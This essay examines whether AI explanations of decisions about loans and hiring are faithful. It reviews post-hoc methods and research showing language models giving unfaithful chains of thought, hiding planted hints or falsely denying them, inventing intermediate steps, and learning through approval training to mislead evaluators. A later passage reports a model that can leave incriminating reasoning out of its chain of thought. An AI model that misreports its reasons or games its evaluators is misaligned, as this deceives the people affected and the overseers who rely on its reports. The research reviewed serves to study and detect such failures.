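The best case for post-hoc methods is that developers can use them to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but only 57% of pages from other websites. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. People with no training in machine learning then used the explanations to pick out irrelevant words, and models retrained without those words did much better on the pages from other websites.

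In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and ten of the students trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three did. The number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. These changes are large, although answering the same questions twice may have made some students more suspicious.

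A developer can treat each explanation as a suggestion and test it by changing the data or the model. If it is wrong, she loses a few hours of work. A wrong or incomplete explanation does more harm to the applicant, who usually can't test it.

Counterfactuals are also useful for recourse. Many people who are refused a loan want the money more than an argument, and from "2,000 euros more" the applicant learns how much extra income she needs. Earning that amount would get her the loan, unlike acting on the letter about housing costs, as long as the lender kept the same rule and nothing else about her changed. A new job might bring in the extra income but also shorten her employment record, which could lower her score in a more complicated model. Wachter and colleagues suggest counterfactuals that combine such changes.

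### Models that need no separate explanation

Lundberg and Lee observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in 2019 and argued, in Leonelli's summary, that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and that high-stakes decisions should therefore use models that people can read directly.

Simple models are sometimes less accurate, which is the usual objection to them, but developers have to check this for each task. On the German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a decision tree that checks at most three conditions for each applicant. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the large tree that produced the odd counterfactual. The test covered only about 200 applicants, and the large tree had no limit on its growth, so a well-tuned black box might have been more accurate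 than both.

A readable model can still make bad decisions. The small tree refused one applicant because of the status of their current account and because the loan would run for more than 31 months. That was the complete and true reason, but the records list the applicant as a good credit risk. Because the rule was readable, a lender could see what had gone wrong and ask whether long loans should count so heavily against an applicant.

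A small decision tree can rarely replace a language model when the task involves reading letters and documents. Leonelli instead proposes combining language models with a readable model. For a welfare benefit, experts would first draw up a Bayesian network, a diagram of the relevant facts and the probabilities that connect them. It would always include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. A language model would fill in these facts from the claimant's documents, the network would calculate the result, and a language model would put that result into words. A claimant could then object to a particular fact or connection.

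Leonelli presents this as a research agenda and calls the step from documents to facts the most uncertain part. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network will calculate correctly from the wrong income. The last step is also risky because a language model writes the text that the claimant receives, and somebody would have to check that text against the network's calculation.

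## How language models give reasons, and when these are not the operative ones

Leonelli's claimant could compare her letter with the network's calculation. When a language model makes the decision, there is no separate calculation to look up, so its own account is often the only evidence of its reasons. Suppose the invented lender drops its rule, gives each application to a language model and asks whether to approve the loan. The lender can ask for reasons after the answer or before it.

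### Reasons after the answer and before it

To produce each word or part of a word, a language model runs the text so far through all its layers once, which researchers call a forward pass. A forward pass can involve hundreds of billions of calculations, but the reader sees only the resulting word or part of a word.

If the lender asks for the answer first, the model has to explain a refusal it has already given, much like the credit officer's colleague. Later passes can still use some internal results from the pass that produced the answer, so the explanation could in principle draw on whatever determined the decision, but the model can write a plausible letter without doing so.

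If the lender asks the model for reasons before the answer, the reasons can affect the answer. But the model also uses the application when it produces the answer, so the applicant's postcode can affect the decision without appearing in the reasons. Suppose the model writes a paragraph about her income that doesn't mention her postcode, and then has an 80% chance of refusing her. An engineer changes only the postcode, leaving the paragraph as it is, and the chance drops to 30%. The original postcode made refusal 50 percentage points more likely than the new one did.

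The words in a chain of thought may matter less than the extra forward passes used to generate them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes chains of thought that act as scaffolding. The model needs the additional computation to reach its answer, but the text doesn't reflect what it computes.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out early on that reasoning written before an answer need not have caused it. They cut chains of thought short after each sentence and checked what the model would answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the rest of the reasoning probably supports a conclusion the model had already reached, though it can still be faithful.

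### Omitted, invented and slanted reasons

Suppose the flagged postcode tips the model's decision against the applicant. Its account of the refusal could mislead her in three different ways.

A language model's explanation of a decision could omit the real cause. For example, a model that refuses a woman a loan might write that her income is modest for the amount she wants to borrow. Her income did count against her, but the explanation leaves out her postcode, which decided the case.

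It could invent a cause and so produce a rationalisation, like the lender's letter about housing costs.

The explanation could also faithfully record reasoning that was slanted from the start. The postcode makes the model judge the rest of the applicant's file more harshly. It calls debts that take up 36% of her income a serious concern, and refuses her because of them. If she lived elsewhere, it would call the same debts manageable. People do something similar, as when the students judged a teacher's accent differently depending on his manner.

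Slanted reasoning is the hardest of these to detect. The passage about debts does influence the answer, so an engineer who deleted it might see the refusal turn into an approval and conclude that the account was faithful. The applicant would also get the loan if she paid off her debts. Her complaint is that the model held her to a stricter standard than other people, as the bank did with Sam, and nobody can see that from her file alone. Testing whether the stated reasons drive the answer would therefore expose an invented reason but miss a slanted one. Slanted reasoning could also be counted as another omission, since the account leaves out why the model judged her so harshly.

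The strength of a model's initial preference for an answer also seems to affect whether its stated reasoning is faithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that writing out the reasoning seldom changed an answer the model had strongly preferred beforehand, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when the initial preference was weak. An answer settled before the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

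### Planting a cause

Researchers usually don't know what produced a model's answer, so many of them introduce a known influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), giving models reasoning problems with prompts that favoured a particular answer. Some prompts attributed that answer to an expert, and others contained worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these prompts systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned the influence.

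Those models are now several generations old. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the same idea to reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to write long chains of thought. They took multiple-choice questions from two standard academic tests and added one of six kinds of hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

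According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a long chain of thought is not necessarily faithful. A model that learned to exploit hints through reward training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives a lower figure for the same research, 1% to 20%, which probably refers to particular kinds of hint rather than an average across all of them.

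Some models made false statements as well as omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, even though a hint had demonstrably affected its answer.

Young ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that relied on their tendency to agree with the user only 53.9% of the time.

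The most important finding for decision subjects is that a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. A refused applicant would normally receive a text based on the answer, while the chain of thought stays with the lender or the model's developer. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. Answers are also much shorter than chains of thought and omit most of their content, which may explain part of the gap. Either way, the lender would have to read the chain of thought to find the hint.

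These percentages are inexact because they depend on the method used to decide whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In earlier work on the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three such methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint leads a model to reconsider option C, and the model finds a good argument for C and adopts it. The written argument produced the answer, although the model looked for that argument because of the hint. This is closer to biased reasoning than to making up a reason, and a test that only checks whether the model mentioned the hint can't distinguish the two.

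### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for false reasons without planting anything in the prompts. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, one with the right answer yes and the other no, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. They asked each of 15 leading models every question ten times and requested step-by-step reasoning.

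Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Other models instead gave the same film different release dates, so that the same answer fitted both questions.

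Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors were in the direction of the model's general bias towards yes or no on questions of that kind.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at limited length | 0.04% |

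The last figure, 0.04%, and the 25% that Chen and colleagues found for the same model have different denominators. The 0.04% is two pairs out of all 4,834, most of which gave the model no reason to go wrong, while the 25% is a share of only the answers that a hint had changed. A model may therefore rarely be swayed by anything improper and still usually fail to report it when that happens.

More reasoning didn't always help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful with a much higher limit on the length of its reasoning. It wrote longer chains of thought and made up grounds for a yes or a no on some questions that it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

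The models might have reached their answers through the reasoning they gave. Changing the order of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and different facts can reasonably lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out, but they found that the lean towards yes or no was already partly present in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. A lender that asked whether an applicant was a good risk might therefore get a different decision from one that asked whether she was a bad risk, with a reasonable argument for each decision.

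### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Also in 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published more direct evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace which internal features contributed to each word the model wrote.

In one test, researchers asked a model for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. A trace of its internal computation showed no sign that it had calculated a cosine. Instead, it had started with the suggested 4 and, because the next step was to multiply by five, worked back to 0.8. When the problem needed only the square root of 0.64, which is easy, the trace matched the steps the model wrote down.

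A reader who checked the multiplication would find no mistake, because the error is in the step that looks like a statement of fact. A made-up figure in a credit assessment would also do the most damage in that kind of step. However, this is a small, old model, and Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Hiring and lending decisions

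Job applications are very different from exam questions and cosines. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names to suggest a different race or gender but kept the qualifications the same. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

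When given only the basic details, the models treated the different versions almost alike. Karvonen and Marks then added information that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, and the gaps always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps persisted when the researchers removed the company's language about diversity.

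They searched the models' stated reasons by keyword and had another language model review them. Neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, a model trained to reason, in a setting where it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged this. Some of these decisions may have changed only because models can be sensitive to small changes in a prompt, but that wouldn't produce a gap this large in one direction.

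Their strongest evidence about the cause came from changing the internal patterns that distinguish race and gender in four open models. Adjusting these patterns to a neutral midpoint reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points. The models' representations of race and gender had therefore contributed to the decisions, whatever reasons the models gave.

Asking for reasons sometimes changed the decision. In one setting, the racial gap disappeared when the models had to write their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the employer wanted only the top 10%. Employers therefore can't count on written reasoning to reduce bias.

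Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for unmentioned factors. A language model read a few applications and suggested what might affect a decision. It then edited other applications to add or remove each factor, and the researchers compared the outcomes. They called a factor unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where it changed the decision. They tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The loan results were as follows:

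| Factor that raised approvals | Models affected | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant is a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Good English | 3 of 7 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

These effects are small for any one applicant, but a shift of three percentage points across 10,000 applications amounts to 300 decisions. A bank that checked only for effects of race and gender would have missed the effect of formal writing. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic effect and leave it to others to judge which effects are improper. They also warn that the edits may have changed more than the intended factor, which could affect the apparent direction of a bias.

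Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one because it considered the applicant's debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem, and approved the other because it decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't cite religion in either response. This looks like slanted reasoning, but the experiment can't show whether the passages about debt influenced the decisions or merely accompanied them. The model may instead have invented its reasons, and the applicant would see the same explanation either way.

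Grok 4.1 Fast was the most open of the seven models and often mentioned an applicant's likely background. In loan decisions, it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers count a dismissal like this as a mention. Their results would therefore not include a model that called an applicant's ethnicity irrelevant but was influenced by it anyway, even though its explanation would be worse than one that left ethnicity out.

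Training a model to reason didn't clearly reduce unmentioned biases. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B with a similar model that lacked this training, and found the same number in each model's loan decisions. All the models in both studies are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to current ones.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

Defenders of chain of thought reply that these experiments mostly use tasks a model could do without writing anything down. If a problem is too hard for a single forward pass, the model has to write out its intermediate results, where a reader can find them. Emmons and colleagues made this case in 2025, distinguishing chains of thought that carry out the computation from those that rationalise an answer. Karvonen and Marks accept a version of this argument, suggesting that reasoning may be more faithful on demanding problems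 than in résumé screening, where a plausible justification is easy to produce.

If a model has to work out a benefit from 12 payslips, its text will probably contain the monthly figures it used, and a claimant could check them. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a chain of thought can be necessary for reaching an answer without containing everything that affects it. The model may need to write down the monthly figures and still be influenced by the claimant's name without mentioning it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also disputes that necessity is enough to make the text a reliable check.

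Language models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve competition maths problems without any chain of thought, rating each problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's latest flagship model, reports that Astra solved half of the problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a similar rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, based on a wider set of tasks. Its authors had previously expected models to reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

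Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When the institute told models to follow a rule about the content of their reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, though control weakened considerably over longer stretches. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. These findings concern what Astra could leave out, and the institute made no claim about how informative Astra's reasoning is overall.

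Other developers publish less comparable figures. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three companies reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic reports scores for "unfaithful thinking" from an automated audit. This behavior appears consistently, although the scores are improving in more powerful models. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report on faithfulness. It describes the reasoning of its new Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of past models.

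The maths results don't translate directly to decisions about people, but many of those decisions never needed written reasoning. In some of Karvonen and Marks's experiments, models screened résumés while allowed to answer only yes or no. A lender that asked such a model for its reasons would get them, though the model could have made the decision just as easily without writing any.

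## Whether training makes models better at defending poor decisions

A model used to screen résumés may have learned in training to write good reasons for its choices, even if it can do the screening without writing any. Much of this training rewards responses that evaluators approve of. An evaluator who reads a decision and its rationale may approve because the decision is right or because the rationale is convincing. The reward is the same in both cases, so training strengthens the model's ability both to make right decisions and to write convincing rationales.

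### Two ways to win approval

In an invented example, a language model decides 1,000 loan applications and writes a rationale for each. It gets 700 right, and evaluators approve 90% of those. They approve 10% of the 300 wrong decisions if the mistakes are easy to see, and 60% if the mistakes are hard to see.

Now suppose training can either help the model get 50 more decisions right or teach it to argue better for its wrong decisions, raising the share of those that evaluators approve by ten percentage points.

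| | Mistakes easy to see | Mistakes hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals before training | 660 | 810 |
| After 50 more right decisions | 700 (+40) | 825 (+15) |
| After better arguments for wrong decisions | 690 (+30) | 840 (+30) |

Being right earns more when mistakes are easy to see, but arguing well earns twice as much when they are hard to see. In general, the share of decisions that evaluators approve is

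cs + (1 − c)b

where c is the share of decisions that are right, s is the share of right decisions that evaluators approve, and b is the share of wrong ones they approve. Turning one wrong decision into a right one adds s − b approvals on average. This gain shrinks as wrong decisions get harder to tell from right ones, and better arguments shrink it further. Once the evaluators approve 70% of wrong decisions, 50 more right ones add only ten approvals instead of 15. If evaluators can't tell the difference at all, accuracy earns nothing.

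The example assumes that both improvements take equal effort, but they may not. If the model had been overlooking a line in each file, training might fix that long before it improved the arguments. Better writing can also help evaluators recognise correct decisions, and that does no harm.

A second model used in place of human evaluators may have its own weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five high-quality models of this kind, including the best available, and found that they were still biased in ways related to length, overconfidence and agreement with the user. The paper offers a fix that reduces simple biases without making the ratings worse, but a developer has to know which bias to target.

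### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models for approval, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), leads people to accept more wrong answers. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The reward came either from a general model of which chatbot responses people prefer or from a model that imitated people's judgements of arguments on this task.

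The other task was to write a short program. The researchers had noticed that evaluators usually checked a program with only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

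| | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. In the middle row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the models were trained, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause.

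The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which exposed its errors. The trained model argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

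When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models gave more right answers and misled people far less. But this reward did not improve the explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure on the reading questions.

### The missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind this experiment and found that the software had cut the training passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The models that supplied the reward weren't given the passages, so the reward couldn't have favoured right answers. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

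They then corrected the set-up for reading questions with the general reward and switched to a newer model. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original experiment. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

Chandna and colleagues reran only this setting, without the human evaluators, so they can't say whether their model's arguments became more persuasive to people. They accept that training for approval gives models an incentive to mislead. About a third of the programming problems had also lost some of their text, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on programs.

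Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. Their original paper hadn't mentioned either feature. Their reply is a weak defence of their original claim that misleading behaviour emerges from standard practice.

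Still, the flawed set-up is similar to the invented lender's, where raters grade the letters without seeing the rule. The experiment is poor evidence about careful training, but it is more relevant to an organisation that has a model write reasons for decisions the model has no information about.

Howe and Carroll (2025) found that training a model in ways that conflict with its later instructions can lead it to argue that it is following them when it is not.

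### Persuasion and accuracy

Research on political persuasion gives more evidence about how developers' efforts to make models persuasive affect accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had almost 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models set up to persuade them. The researchers then rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims, using software they had validated against professional fact-checkers.

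In one experiment, a model generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade the person most. With open-source models, this shifted opinions by another 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, both small changes. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training differed more. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hadn't disclosed what it changed, so the drop in accuracy may have had nothing to do with persuasion.

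Training for persuasion didn't always reduce accuracy. Training open-source models to imitate the most persuasive conversations raised the accuracy of their claims by 4.89 percentage points, but didn't make the models detectably more persuasive.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and they made more mistakes when they packed more claims into a conversation. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims therefore look like a by-product of finding more things to say. This is mildly reassuring, because it means training for persuasion need not reward falsehood as such, though it still wouldn't discourage falsehoods that the audience didn't notice.

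Audiences seem to be bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with expert human persuaders. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If a model were trained on approval from people like these, it would be rewarded about as much for a false claim as for a true one.

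The models' advantage over the expert debaters seems to have come from writing longer replies faster. The models wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had been coached on the AI that beat them.

### From political arguments to refusal letters

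A refusal letter gives a model fewer opportunities to persuade than a conversation does. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two leading models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. A short letter also can't contain dozens of claims, so a model that writes one may be no more persuasive than a skilled human, although it can write thousands a day.

Decision subjects also differ from people discussing government policy in a paid survey. The refused applicant wants the loan and knows her own finances, so she would probably notice if the letter got her rent wrong. She would be much less likely to notice a false claim about how often similar borrowers default, because the lender does not publish its default rates, whereas anyone can look up public statistics relevant to a political argument.

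The political effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters for elections, but it is less reassuring where people have to act quickly. A credit officer may sign off a recommendation within minutes, and an applicant may have only a few weeks to complain. If a letter stops her from complaining in time, it makes little difference that she later finds it unconvincing.

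Finally, these experiments measured whether people moved towards a position the researchers had assigned to the persuader. They didn't measure whether people got better or worse at telling right decisions from wrong ones, which is what matters for rationales. The experiments in the next section test that directly. The finding that applies best to rationales is that readers struggle to recognise false claims, because this difficulty depends on what they can check and not on the topic being political.

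### Training for answers that people can check

Developers could instead reward a model for giving reasons that help an evaluator catch mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They first found that a model rewarded only for right answers wrote solutions that people with limited time struggled to check.

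Their alternative used a large model that wrote solutions and a much smaller one that checked them. Training alternated between two steps:

1. The small model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The large model practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for solutions that were right and convinced the checker. In the "sneaky" role it earned rewards for solutions that were wrong and convinced the checker.

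Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no humans took part in the training. This is good evidence that training can make a model's reasons more useful to a reader who knows less than the model.

The scheme corrects the fault in the invented loan example. In its formal version, a right answer from the helpful role always scores higher than a wrong one, so the model can't make up for a bad decision with a convincing argument. But the same training made the sneaky solutions better at fooling people. The helpful model, trained to be checkable as well as right, also solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

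The method is harder to apply to decisions about people, because it requires problems with known answers. A lender eventually learns which of its borrowers repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has the least information about the refusals it has to justify. It could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, though it would probably lose money on some of them.

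A solution can also be checkable without being faithful to how the model found it, so Kirchner and colleagues treat legibility and explanation as separate properties. Being able to check the solution is enough in maths, but not for a loan refusal that may have depended on something the lender isn't allowed to use. A sound calculation of the applicant's debts can't rule out that the model refused her because of her postcode.

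### Two advocates instead of one

Persuasive arguments may do less harm when someone equally persuasive argues the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to answer questions about stories they hadn't read. Two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, the "consultant", which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

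| Judges' share of right answers | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by having them write up to 16 arguments and picking the one that seemed most convincing. When the judges were language models, greater persuasiveness led to more right answers in debates but fewer with consultants. The extra skill helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, but it helped consultants more when they argued for the wrong one.

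The same improvement in arguing can therefore help or harm a judge, depending on whether anyone argues the other side. A refused loan applicant is like a judge with one consultant, except that she usually can't ask it questions. The experiment also had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A good lender would be wrong less often, so believing its explanations would mislead applicants less often.

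The experiment's design favoured debate in some respects. The judges could trust quotations that the software had verified, and the researchers chose questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. There is no such agreed answer on whether a lender should count a postcode against an applicant. Results with debate have also varied. Kirchner and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which debate failed to help people with limited time, and a 2023 experiment in which human judges did better with two debaters than with one consultant.

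A lender could use the idea by having a second model argue for approving each application before an officer decides. That model would need to see approved applicants' files as well, so it could point out when the lender had approved similar people in other postcodes.

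## How people respond to reasons attached to wrong decisions

A credit officer who reads a model's recommendation and the reasons for it can accept the recommendation or pass the file to a colleague. Suppose the system is right with probability r. The officer accepts its rationale with probability a when the recommendation is right and with probability b when it is wrong. The chance that a recommendation she accepts is right is

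ra / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Here b is the rate of overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong.

If the system is right 80% of the time, 800 of every 1,000 recommendations are right and 200 are wrong. An officer who accepts 90% of the right ones (a = 0.9) and 30% of the wrong ones (b = 0.3) accepts 720 right recommendations and 60 wrong ones. If a second reviewer, who is right 70% of the time, decides the 220 cases the officer rejects, 154 of those decisions are right, for a total of 874 right decisions. The table compares this result with those for two other kinds of rationale.

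| Rationales | a | b | Accepted, out of 1,000 | Share of accepted that are right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 780 | 92.3% | 87.4% |
| More persuasive | 0.98 | 0.90 | 964 | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| More revealing | 0.95 | 0.10 | 780 | 97.4% | 91.4% |

With the more persuasive rationales, two human reviewers add less than one percentage point to what the system achieves alone. The officer accepts the same number of recommendations in the first and last rows, so a manager who tracked only her acceptance rate couldn't tell ordinary rationales from revealing ones.

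The calculation assumes that every case has a right answer, and that the second reviewer ignores the rationale and is equally accurate on all the rejected cases. Officers may reject the harder cases, which would make the second reviewer less accurate. The calculation also treats a and b as fixed, though people may read less carefully once they learn that a system is usually right.

If the second reviewer is right with probability q, final accuracy is

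q + r(1 − q)a − (1 − r)qb

Suppose a rationale makes the officer more willing to accept all recommendations, so that a and b rise by the same amount. Final accuracy then changes by (r − q) times that amount. Accuracy rises if the system is more accurate than the second reviewer and falls if the system is less accurate, but in both cases the officer is no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

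### When people are as accurate as the machine

Early studies often found that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed such studies and found that the system alone had nearly always outperformed the person and the system together. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the system's help, while the system alone spotted them 87.0% of the time. Anything that made those people agree with the system more often would therefore have looked helpful, even an explanation that contained no information.

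Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the system was about as good as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw only its recommendation and how confident it was, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation for a review highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and the explanation for a logic question was a short argument. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for right answers from a textbook and made up arguments for wrong answers in the same style, so the arguments had no connection to how the model had reached its answers.

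People judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own, 89% when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not detectably improve on showing the confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the system's preferred answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The formula predicts this cancellation if explanations raise a and b about equally and people who reject a recommendation are about as accurate as the system.

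Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only the system's confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes unaided. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they came to trust the system less.

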